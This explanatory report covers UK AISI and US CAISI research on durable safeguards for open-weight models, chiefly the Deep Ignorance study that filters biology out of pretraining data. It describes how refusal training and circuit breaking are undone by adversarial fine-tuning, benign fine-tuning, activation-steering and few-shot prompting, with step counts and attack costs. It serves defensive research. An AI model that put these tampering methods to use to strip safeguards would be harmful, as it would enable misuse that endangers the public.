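# Government AI safety institute research on durable safeguards for open-weight models

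## Why safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove, and which institutes study the problem

An open-weight AI model is one whose parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples are OpenAI's gpt-oss and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Publishing the weights is useful because it lets outside researchers study how a model works internally and spreads control over the technology beyond a few companies. But anyone who has the weights can also change them in ways that remove the protections the developer built in. Researchers use "tampering" to mean altering a model's weights or internal activations (the values it computes as it runs) to bring out behaviour the developer tried to prevent. A durable safeguard still works after someone has tampered with the model. No known safeguard withstands unlimited tampering, so durability is a matter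 of degree.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), work on the problem, which has become more pressing as open models have improved. *Updates on AISI's work* includes a July 2026 test in which recent open-weight models did about as well at hacking tasks as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays this small, most of the capabilities that worry developers in their newest closed models will be available in downloadable models within a year.

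### How a model gets its knowledge and its refusals

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict how a text continues. gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion weights. A computer sets the weights during training by repeatedly running the model on a batch of text, comparing its predictions with what came next, and adjusting the weights to make those predictions slightly better. Each round is called a training step.

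Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this procedure over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), many of them from the web. Models pick up most of their core knowledge here, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey whose co-authors include several AISI researchers. The model learns from whatever the text contains, including any papers on how a virus becomes more transmissible.

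A model fresh from pretraining mainly continues text, which makes it a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, use "fine-tuning" to mean further training on a smaller dataset with a lower learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The rate is often between a tenth and a thousandth of the pretraining rate. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples of dangerous requests followed by answers that decline them. After enough examples, the model declines similar new requests. It still has whatever it learned about viruses in pretraining, unless the fine-tuning happened to erase it.

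### What a hosted model has that a downloaded one lacks

Most people use AI models through a company's servers, sending text and getting text back while the weights stay with the company. The company can therefore filter both requests and answers, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

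Casper and colleagues compare that episode with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Had evaluators found a comparable fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have taken down the official download page and published a corrected version, but it could not have changed or recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

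The developer cannot enforce the other protections either. A filter is a separate program, and whoever runs the model can leave it out. Developers may still have good reason to supply one, as the UK AI Security Institute observed in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), because filters prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and save work for businesses that build the model into products. Nobody monitors a private copy, and its user has no account to close. The only remaining safeguard is the behaviour trained into the weights.

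In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had deliberately modified to remove their safeguards. Some of these users were presumably impatient with models that refuse harmless questions, but other modifications clearly serve harmful purposes. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Safeguards can also be lost by accident, when fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

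People also keep finding prompts that get past the protections on hosted models. But a company that learns of such a prompt can block it for every user the same day, while the developer of an open model has no way to do this.

### Why fine-tuning tends to cover an ability without deleting it

Refusal training might erase a model's dangerous knowledge, or it might leave the knowledge intact and change only how the model responds when someone asks for it. The results look identical from the outside. To find out which of these fine-tuning generally does, Jain and colleagues built very small models whose abilities they knew exactly, because commercial models are too complicated to settle the question.

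In pretraining, one of these models learned to count letters in a string, nearly always the a's and very rarely the b's. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get these strings right either by learning to count b's properly or by counting the a's and adding one. It did the latter, and it did badly on strings without exactly one more b than a.

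Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, meaning a minimal transformation on top of an existing ability that persists underneath. After fine-tuning, they could still recover the number of a's from the model's inner layers. At low learning rates, the wrapper consisted of about 5 to 15 neurons. Fine-tuning usually left the underlying computation in place, though higher learning rates sometimes changed it too.

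A further experiment used small language models that write children's stories and had learned in pretraining, among other things, to include plot twists. The researchers fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, using three methods and two learning rates, and then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they pretrained a control model on stories without twists and then trained it to write twists in the same way. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control model and for one of the models in which fine-tuning had suppressed twists most thoroughly.

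| Training steps | Learned twists, then had them trained away | Never saw a twist in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

At the start, nobody could have told these two models apart by reading their stories, but 30 steps later the difference was obvious. An automatic classifier counted the twists, which may be why the control model does not begin at zero. Nearly all the percentages that Jain and colleagues give are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from a small batch of stories and is not very reliable on its own. The direction is more consistent, since all six models with "deleted" twists wrote more of them than the control did after both 30 and 300 steps.

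None of these models was large or contained dangerous knowledge, so applying the result to refusal training in a commercial model is an extrapolation. If refusal training does only add a wrapper around what the model has already learned, a person who wants its knowledge of virology would not have to teach it any, because a little further training would be enough to weaken the wrapper. This would also explain why fine-tuning a model on an unrelated task can weaken its safeguards by accident.

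The right-hand column of the table suggests a different approach, which is to keep unwanted material out of the training data from the start. The model that had never seen a twist took longest to produce them because it had to learn them from nothing, but it did learn to after 3,000 steps of training on suitable stories. Robert Kirk, who ran the story experiments, later joined AISI, and in 2025 the institute tested the same idea at much larger scale by keeping dangerous biology out of a model's pretraining text.

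### The short life of safeguards added after pretraining

By the end of 2023, several research groups had shown that a small amount of adversarial fine-tuning (fine-tuning to restore or add a harmful capability) could undo ordinary refusal training. Other researchers responded with methods meant to go deeper than refusal training. Unlearning trains a finished model to suppress knowledge it already has. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material. Some groups simulated tampering during training, hoping to make the model resistant to it.

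Researchers compare these methods by tamper resistance, which is how much tampering a safeguard takes before it fails, often counted in training steps. Casper and colleagues find that developers often report that a defence withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning, but that it fails much sooner when others attack it, so new claims should be treated with caution. Standard safety fine-tuning and unlearning have failed within dozens of steps, and the best result to survive outside testing is around several hundred steps. The few methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

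The discrepancy arises partly because researchers have trained their defences against a narrow class of attacks. An outsider can try other attacks, or the same ones with different settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) systematically tested such variations on 21 open-weight models, five of them specially hardened versions. For every model, at least one form of tampering broke the safeguards and left general abilities largely intact.

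Safeguards have not become much harder to remove since then. AISI wrote in August 2025 that people could undo current protective fine-tuning with ["just dozens of training examples in a matter of minutes"](UK AI Security Institute).

A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still estimated that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. The statement has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, but it is weaker confirmation than that suggests, because the number comes from the survey by Casper and colleagues, and Stephen Casper is a lead writer of both documents.

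A few hundred steps take very little computation. According to the survey, even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material may be harder for an attacker, but nobody has established how much of an obstacle that is.

### AISI, CAISI and EleutherAI

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, directed it towards chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and away from bias and freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the original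 mandate, while Kyle insisted that the work would not change. The new remit fits open-weight models well enough, since a modified model can assist several of the listed crimes. On 24 February, a ministerial statement, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), gave the institute a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, describe how exposed this leaves it. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and 17 days passed before access resumed. Open-weight models are a partial exception because AISI can download them, but only once they are available to everyone. To test an open model while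 the results could still affect its release, AISI needs the developer's cooperation, as it does with a closed model.

The American body also began as an AI Safety Institute, tasked with developing tests and guidelines. It dates from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first agreements for access to new models, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

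In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the conversion of the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards, and evaluations of risks to national security, and mentions no power to compel anyone. It also assigns CAISI to evaluate the AI systems of "adversary" countries and the spread of foreign models. This work covers open-weight models, since many of the strongest are Chinese.

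The two institutes often work together. In 2025 they jointly tested the security of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems (NIST, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, 2025), and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AISI has also published research on how to build durable safeguards, while CAISI's public work on open-weight models consists mostly of guidance for developers and tests of released models.

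The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did its best-known work on the subject with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains language models and publishes their weights, training data and code. This openness is useful because researchers who want to test the effect of leaving a subject out of a model's training data have to train the model from scratch and know everything in that data. Some large developers report filtering harmful text out of their training data, but AISI noted in 2025 that the details and effectiveness of their methods were not public.

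## The 2025 filtering experiment: how the data were filtered and the models trained

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on the same text with much of its biology removed. They hypothesised that if a model cannot learn unsafe knowledge during pretraining, an attacker will find it much harder to elicit harmful behaviour later.

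EleutherAI's shorter article about the study, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, gives the example that a model without knowledge of bomb-making is unlikely to help a bomber, even if it never refuses a request. EleutherAI hoped that filtering would be enough against attackers who have little material to train the model on, though O'Brien (2026) later worried that the paper had been too optimistic.

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea. Kyle O'Brien, also of EleutherAI, led the filtering and pretraining, and AISI's Stephen Casper led the work on rival safeguards and the attacks on the finished models. Four more AISI researchers gave technical, logistical and writing support or advice. Oxford's contribution is hard to separate from AISI's because the two Oxford-affiliated authors, Yarin Gal and Xander Davies, also worked at AISI.

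CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the graphics processors (GPUs) that EleutherAI used to develop the filters. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs, and the attacks ran on Isambard, a British academic cluster. The contract is small by the standards of commercial AI, but few universities or charities can spend that much on one experiment. EleutherAI thinks this is partly why the question went unstudied for so long. Companies have the money, but they have commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet about their training data.

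### The two-stage filter

The pretraining data contained about 410 million documents, too many to check individually with a large language model. The team therefore began with a simple word search and used a more careful method only on the documents the search flagged.

Both stages used papers from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of test questions and documents for research on hazardous knowledge in language models. Its biology part includes 24,453 scientific papers on topics such as virology and viral vectors. These papers contain proxy knowledge, which is harmless in itself but close to what a maker of biological weapons would need. Another 66,360 papers cover general biology for contrast.

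To build the blocklist, the team used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from the proxy papers, leaving out words common in ordinary writing. They then used the model again to discard terms unrelated to biological risk. They also compared how often each term occurred in the proxy papers and in the general biology papers, and kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in the proxy papers. This left 6,178 terms. O'Brien and colleagues write in their main text that the terms came from all 24,453 papers, but in the appendix they give the source as only 15,231 of them, which is probably the exact figure.

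Some of the terms are specific, such as "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola), and others are as broad as "bioinformatics". A document counted as suspect if it contained at least two of them. Under this rule, 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the annealing documents went straight into the training data.

In a labelled test set, the blocklist flagged 98% of the documents that contained proxy knowledge, but only 44% of the documents it flagged contained any. The share of flagged documents that are false alarms is probably higher on the open web, because very few web pages contain proxy knowledge, while more than a third of the test documents did.

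The second stage was meant to recover some of the harmless documents. It used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classifying text, which the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. About a third of these contained proxy knowledge. The expert labels covered almost only scientific papers, but the web also has lecture transcripts, news articles and exam questions. The team therefore used Llama models to rewrite papers in those three forms and to label tens of thousands of web documents that the blocklist had flagged.

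The classifier gives each passage a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain proxy knowledge. The team set a low threshold, removing a document if any passage in it scored above 0.0105.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, illustrate the two stages with three sentences. One about Albert Camus contains no blocked term and goes straight through. Advice to cover your cough so as not to spread pathogens contains one, but the classifier clears it. A sentence that begins to list the steps for creating a pathogen fails both checks. (The illustration is simplified, since a real document needs two blocked terms to reach the classifier.)

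The team built a strong filter and a weak filter from the two stages. Of every 1,000 documents in the annealing data, the blocklist flagged about 94, and the strong filter removed them all. The weak filter passed them to the classifier and removed only the roughly 50 that the classifier rejected. The team then replaced those 50 with other documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science in the data roughly the same.

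During pretraining, both filters used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of documents. The "weak" and "strong" models were therefore pretrained on the same filtered data, and their training differed only in the last eleventh.

### What the filter cost and what it threw away

O'Brien and colleagues estimate the computing needed to train one model as C = 8.32 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They measured the factor 8.32, the number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token, in their own runs. With 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, C is about 3.14 × 10²² operations.

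The main text reports that the classifier used 0.83% of the training compute, but the appendix shows that this figure covers all the filtering work that needed GPUs, with the classifier applied to both pretraining and annealing data. About half of it went on generating synthetic examples with Llama. Running the finished classifier over the documents used only about 0.25% of the training compute. The weak filter, which needs the classifier only for annealing, used 0.61% in total. These figures exclude the blocklist, which runs on CPUs and needs very little compute. The percentage could well be lower for a larger model, since a developer has to build the filter only once.

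The loss of harmless text was a larger drawback. O'Brien and colleagues write that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, and the samples they print support this. Even the weak filter removed a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025) therefore overstates the filters' precision when it describes the pipeline as removing only the relevant material, around 8–9% of the dataset.

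The team deliberately over-filtered because they cared more about missing dangerous documents than about losing harmless ones. This is reasonable for an experiment, but a company training a commercial model would be less willing to give up a twelfth of its data, and the resulting model might serve virologists and vaccine researchers poorly.

### The models

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B, an earlier EleutherAI model. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a large collection of English web pages. Annealing added 50 billion tokens, half of them from web pages not used in pretraining. The other half came mainly from research papers, examples of instructions with answers, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The team included more science than is usual at this stage, because an unfiltered model with little knowledge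 of biology would have made a poor comparison.

All the models had identical settings apart from the filtering. The filtered models had less text, so they trained on a small part of it twice to reach the same 550 billion tokens. One training run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

This design let the team attribute differences in knowledge to the filter, as EleutherAI points out. Outsiders cannot do this for commercial models whose developers report filtering, because they have no unfiltered version of the same model to compare.

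Because the team trained several models, none of them is very capable. It trained them only until the unfiltered baseline passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions and spent the rest of its budget on filtering experiments. The baseline ended at 53%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, scores 72%. The models also had no chat training. According to EleutherAI's model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, they do not follow instructions and often fall into repetition. The study therefore had to measure their knowledge of facts because it could not test how well they help plan an experiment.

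EleutherAI released 18 models, including the baseline, models with different combinations of filters, versions with added safeguards, and two trained on deliberately false biology. It also released snapshots of most models from different points in training, so that other researchers can study whether and how the knowledge forms. As a precaution, the team did not publish the documents it had filtered out.

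### Circuit breaking, the rival safeguard

A comparison with the unfiltered model shows whether filtering works at all. To test whether it works better than existing methods, the team also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. In earlier tests, Zora Che and colleagues, including Casper and AISI's Robert Kirk, had found circuit breaking to be the most tamper-resistant method available.

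Each layer of a language model passes its activations on to later layers as a long list of numbers. Circuit breaking changes these activations for harmful text and leaves them alone for everything else. It needs a set of benign texts and a set of harmful ones. Let h be the activations that the original model produces at some layer for a given text, and h′ those of the modified model. Training then pursues two goals:

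- For benign text, h′ should stay as close as possible to h.
- For harmful text, h′ should be orthogonal to h, meaning that the two lists, treated as directions in space, are at right angles (h · h′ = 0).

When the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, they have no component in the old direction. Later layers no longer receive the information in the form they learned to use, and the model's processing of the subject breaks down. The team did this at six of the model's 32 layers, training only small add-on components called low-rank adapters, which change the model's behaviour without retraining all of its weights.

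A second version added latent adversarial training. During training, an automated adversary alters the model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour as strongly as it can, and the model is trained to resist anyway. This is meant to find abilities that ordinary prompts would not reveal and train against those too. The team had the adversary make four attempts to improve its alterations for every training step. Earlier work had found that latent adversarial training made safeguards modestly harder to remove.

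O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, a method that Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024 specifically for open-weight models. TAR simulates tampering during training. O'Brien and colleagues thought it took a lot of compute and was delicate to run, and two earlier studies had found that it had limited success against fine-tuning attacks and damaged the model's fluency and general abilities. They also regard it as similar to a method they used, circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. The main difference is that TAR's simulated attacker changes the model's weights, while the one in latent adversarial training changes its activations.

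These are fair reasons, but they mean that O'Brien and colleagues directly compared filtering with only one family of methods, circuit breaking. They describe filtering as more than ten times as durable as safeguards added after pretraining, but for other methods they rely on results from earlier papers, and they acknowledge that attacks in different papers are difficult to compare.

### Measuring dangerous knowledge with harmless questions

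The team measured biological knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. One question asks which kind of viral vector, a virus adapted to carry genes, works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Gene therapists would know the answer, and it would not enable anyone to build a weapon. A model that answers many such questions correctly is more likely to be one that can provide dangerous details too. Because the questions are harmless, the team could publish its methods and results.

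However, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on this test scores 46%, presumably because the correct option tends to need more words and qualifications. The unfiltered model scored 53%, only seven points more. This is a serious problem because a filtered model could lose all its biology knowledge and still appear to have a good deal of it.

To test how well models could guess the answers, the team gave three larger models the four options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, had probably not memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends before WMDP came out. The team then made two repaired versions of the test.

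The robust multiple-choice version drops the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the dropped questions and 43% on the rest. Some of the dropped questions may have tested real knowledge, since a model with knowledge of biology can sometimes identify the one true statement among four without seeing the question. The robust version also keeps questions that only one or two of the models answered correctly from the options alone.

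The cloze version avoids showing the options together. The model receives only the question, and the researchers calculate how probable it considers each of the four answers as a continuation. If an answer has n tokens and the model gives them the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is:

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n keeps the score from favouring short answers, since every extra token makes an answer less probable. A model cannot compare the options in this format, so most test-taking tricks stop working. The team excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those that include "all of the above", which left 1,076 questions.

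The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter had removed exam-like text, leaving them unfamiliar with the format. The team tested this by fine-tuning the baseline and the weakly filtered model on almost 100,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two percentage points on the robust version, so the gap between them stayed the same. This is good evidence that the filtered model lacks the knowledge.

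### Results before any tampering

The table gives EleutherAI's published scores, in per cent, for the five main models before anyone tried to modify them. Random guessing would give a score of about 25 on either biology test. General ability is the average score on four standard tests, which cover exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), physical common sense (PIQA), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag).

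| Model | Biology, robust multiple choice | Biology, cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 54.1 |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4 | 24.4 | 56.4 |

In the cloze format, both filtered models score at or close to chance. EleutherAI says its best filters reduce biology scores to near-random levels, which is accurate for this format but not for multiple choice. In multiple choice, the unfiltered model scores 18 points above chance and the filtered models still score nine or ten points above it, so filtering removed only about half of the advantage. Some of the remaining advantage may come from guesswork, and some from general biology that helps a model rule out wrong answers. The small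 difference between the strong and weak filters on this test means little, because with 868 questions a score can easily be off by a point or two.

Filtering did little harm to general ability. The strong filter lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter lowered it by almost nothing. The weak filter appears to have improved the average score, but nearly all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, where scores changed a great deal for reasons other than filtering. The unfiltered model fell from 63% to 47% on LAMBADA during annealing. O'Brien and colleagues also scored high-school and college biology separately, since a good filter should preserve that knowledge, and found only minor effects.

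EleutherAI was surprised that removing so much text made so little difference. Results from a less aggressive filter suggest that much of the removal was unnecessary. For one of the additional models, the team used the classifier throughout and raised its threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5. This filter removed under 1% of the pretraining documents and about 2% of the annealing documents, yet it achieved around 60% of the strong filter's reduction in the average biology score. Most of the text the blocklist removed apparently had little to do with the questions in WMDP-Bio, so a better classifier might get the same result while removing much less data.

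The team also tried to elicit the missing answers with prompts alone, without changing the weights. One attack put 16 sample questions with correct answers before the real question. Circuit breaking resisted this better than filtering did, although the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. Another attack used an automated search to find a string of characters that made correct answers more likely when placed before any question. On average, filtering resisted this attack better than circuit breaking did.

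On these results, a developer would have little reason to prefer filtering. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training matched or beat filtering on both biology tests, did about as little damage to other capabilities, and can be applied to an existing model. Filtering requires training a new model from scratch, and the case for it depends on how well the safeguards withstand fine-tuning by an attacker.

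## How much fine-tuning the filtered models withstood

Circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well as long as nobody altered the models. O'Brien and colleagues then tampered with them in three ways: fine-tuning them on papers about the missing subject, fine-tuning them on harmless text, and altering their activations while they answered questions.

The team published the scores after tampering only as graphs, so the table gives EleutherAI's exact scores before tampering, in per cent, and describes the effect of fine-tuning in words. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent in either format.

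| Model | Multiple choice, before | Cloze, before | After fine-tuning on biology papers | After fine-tuning on harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | Higher than before | Graph only |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | Higher than before, but below the unfiltered model | Unchanged |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | Higher than before, but below the unfiltered model | Unchanged |
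| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking (two versions) | 27.4 and 29.5 | 24.4 and 29.1 | Back at the unfiltered model's level | Safeguard quickly lost |

### Fine-tuning on the papers behind the test

The main attack used the WMDP proxy papers, which the team had also used in building its filter. The team trained each model on about 80,000 passages twice in batches of 16, for a total of 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. It attacked each model four times, twice by adjusting all the weights and twice by training only low-rank adapters, the small add-on components that circuit breaking also uses.

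This was a hard test, because WMDP includes questions based on some of these same papers. Few real attackers would have material that matched their needs so closely.

Fine-tuning raised every model's score. In EleutherAI's article, O'Brien and colleagues write that a small amount of tampering returned the circuit-broken model to the unfiltered model's level, while the filtered models were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model at the end. In an online summary of the paper, O'Brien described the filtered models' final scores as "well below" the unfiltered model's.

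The result fits what Jain and colleagues found with their story-writing models. Circuit breaking left the knowledge in place, so a little training restored access to it, while the filtered models had to learn the subject from the papers. The filtered models had not caught up after 10,000 steps, whereas the story model that had never seen a plot twist caught up within 3,000, perhaps because a body of scientific facts takes longer to learn than a storytelling habit.

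How good this result is depends on what counts as withstanding an attack. O'Brien and colleagues call a filtered model tamper-resistant if its score stays below the baseline after tampering, so a model can learn a good deal of the filtered-out subject and still pass. It is also unclear from the definition whether the baseline is the unfiltered model as released or the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the same papers. The choice matters because the unfiltered model improved under the same attack.

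A developer deciding whether filtering is worthwhile would care most about the first comparison. An attacker who can raise a filtered model to the unfiltered model's starting level has recovered everything the filter withheld, even if the same effort would have improved the unfiltered model further.

Another reason for caution is that the graphs average all four attacks, while an attacker would use whichever worked best. Adjusting all the weights probably teaches a model new facts more effectively than training small adapters does. If so, the average overstates how well the filtered models resisted the stronger attack.

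### Fine-tuning on harmless text

The second test repeated the first with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. It simulated how many businesses adapt an open model to their own documents, without intending to remove a safeguard.

Circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training, quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This is the clearest advantage of filtering in the study, and it doesn't depend on the threshold used to decide whether a safeguard has failed.

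Apparently almost any further training can repair the disruption that circuit breaking causes. A person could therefore recover the knowledge without any biology texts, and a company might restore it without noticing. Neither can happen with a filtered model, because Wikipedia articles on other subjects contain too little of the knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering largely removes the threat from attackers with very few resources, who may have only a handful of examples of the dangerous material.

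### Altering the activations

The third test changed the model's activations instead of its weights. An automated search looked for a change that would make the model answer 32 practice questions correctly. The team then applied that change while the model answered the remaining test questions, and ran the procedure three times.

Here the results depended on the question format. In the cloze format, where the model never sees the four options together, filtering held up better than circuit breaking. In multiple choice the attack was, in the words of O'Brien and colleagues, "surprisingly effective" against the filtered models, and circuit breaking with latent adversarial training did better. This is the exception they have in mind when they write that the filtered models resisted tampering best in all cases but one. (Circuit breaking had also resisted prompts with sample questions better,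 but prompting isn't tampering.)

The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which seems likely. A model can't learn much virology from 32 practice questions, so the extra correct answers must have come from knowledge the models already had or from better guessing. If the attack had brought out existing knowledge, the cloze scores should have risen too, but they didn't. One way to check would be to run the attack with only the answer options visible, since a model that still improved could only be guessing better.

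Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training also had an advantage in this test, because the model had already been trained against the same kind of attack. Fine-tuning attacks, which it had not been trained against, easily defeated the defense.

### What "more than an order of magnitude" compares

O'Brien and colleagues write that filtering outperformed existing post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. They compare the 10,000 steps of their own attack with the point at which earlier safeguards failed, which they put at several hundred steps or fewer. The ratio is about 11 for a safeguard that lasts 900 steps, about 33 for one that lasts 300, and in the hundreds for those that fail within a few dozen, so their claim is cautious.

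Other safeguards broke after several hundred steps, while the team stopped fine-tuning the filtered models at 10,000, before they had caught up with the unfiltered one. By that standard, their breaking point is somewhere beyond 10,000 steps, but the experiment doesn't show how far beyond. Filtering might have failed much earlier under a stricter standard, such as counting a safeguard as broken once the biology score had risen by five points.

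The amount of training in a step also varies, because a step can contain one example or more than a hundred. O'Brien and colleagues list earlier fine-tuning attacks that tried to draw out hazardous biology knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters. The attack with the most steps, by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, ran for 3,000 steps of one example each. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, ran 500 steps of up to 128 examples each, or at most 64,000 examples in total, counting repeats. The attack on the filtered models used 160,000 examples, also counting repeats.

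It was the largest attack on the list, though only about two and a half times the size of the previous largest. The tenfold figure describes how long the safeguards lasted, not how much harder the team attacked its models than anyone had before. Eric Wallace and colleagues, who worked on the problem at the same time, also reported extensive fine-tuning attacks but did not publish their size.

The public announcement left out most of these distinctions. In it, the University of Oxford described filtering as "over ten times more effective" than the best earlier methods. Circuit breaking had matched filtering before anyone tampered with the models, but a reader would probably take the phrase to mean that filtering removed ten times as much dangerous knowledge. The announcement also quotes a co-author of the study as saying that the filtered model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities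 even after further training attempts. This overstates the result, because further training did raise the filtered models' scores.

### What the attack cost

An attacker will care about the absolute amount of work, however well the filtered models compare with other safeguards. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train each model. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. Training one of the models from scratch took about 15,632 GPU-hours on the slightly older H100, about 460 times as many.

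The team paid at most about $7 per GPU-hour, by a rough estimate from its $476,000 computing contract. The models that EleutherAI released required at least four pretraining runs of 500 billion tokens and eight annealing runs of 50 billion, or 2.4 trillion tokens in total. At 15,632 GPU-hours per 550 billion tokens, this comes to about 68,000 GPU-hours. The hourly price was lower if the contract also covered failed or unreleased runs.

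At $7 per GPU-hour, the attack would cost about $240. The H200 may rent for more than the H100, but even if the whole contract had paid for a single model, the price would have been about $30 per GPU-hour and the attack would have cost about $1,000. An attacker would probably need several attempts to find settings that work, which might bring the total to a few thousand dollars, an amount many individuals could afford.

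O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more, and the additional steps cost very little. On this view, a safeguard that survives 10,000 steps offers hardly more protection against a determined attacker than one that survives 1,000, if the attacker has data to train on.

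### Whether data would hold an attacker back

How well filtering protects against deliberate misuse therefore depends on how easily an attacker can get training data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be the main bottleneck. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. From this, O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble something comparable. They add that truly dangerous material could be much harder to assemble than WMDP, whose papers are fairly harmless.

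The $200,000 cost of creating WMDP, though far more than the $240 for computing, probably overstates the obstacle to an attacker. It covers writing exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and WMDP also includes material on hacking. The biology papers were already listed in PubMed, a public index of medical research, so WMDP's creators paid only to select them. Researchers can also apply to download the finished collection.

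Software can do much of the choosing, as the filtering experiment showed. The team's full filtering run covered hundreds of millions of documents and took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, or at most about $20,000 at the price calculated above, which is close to the lower end of the team's own estimate for an attacker.

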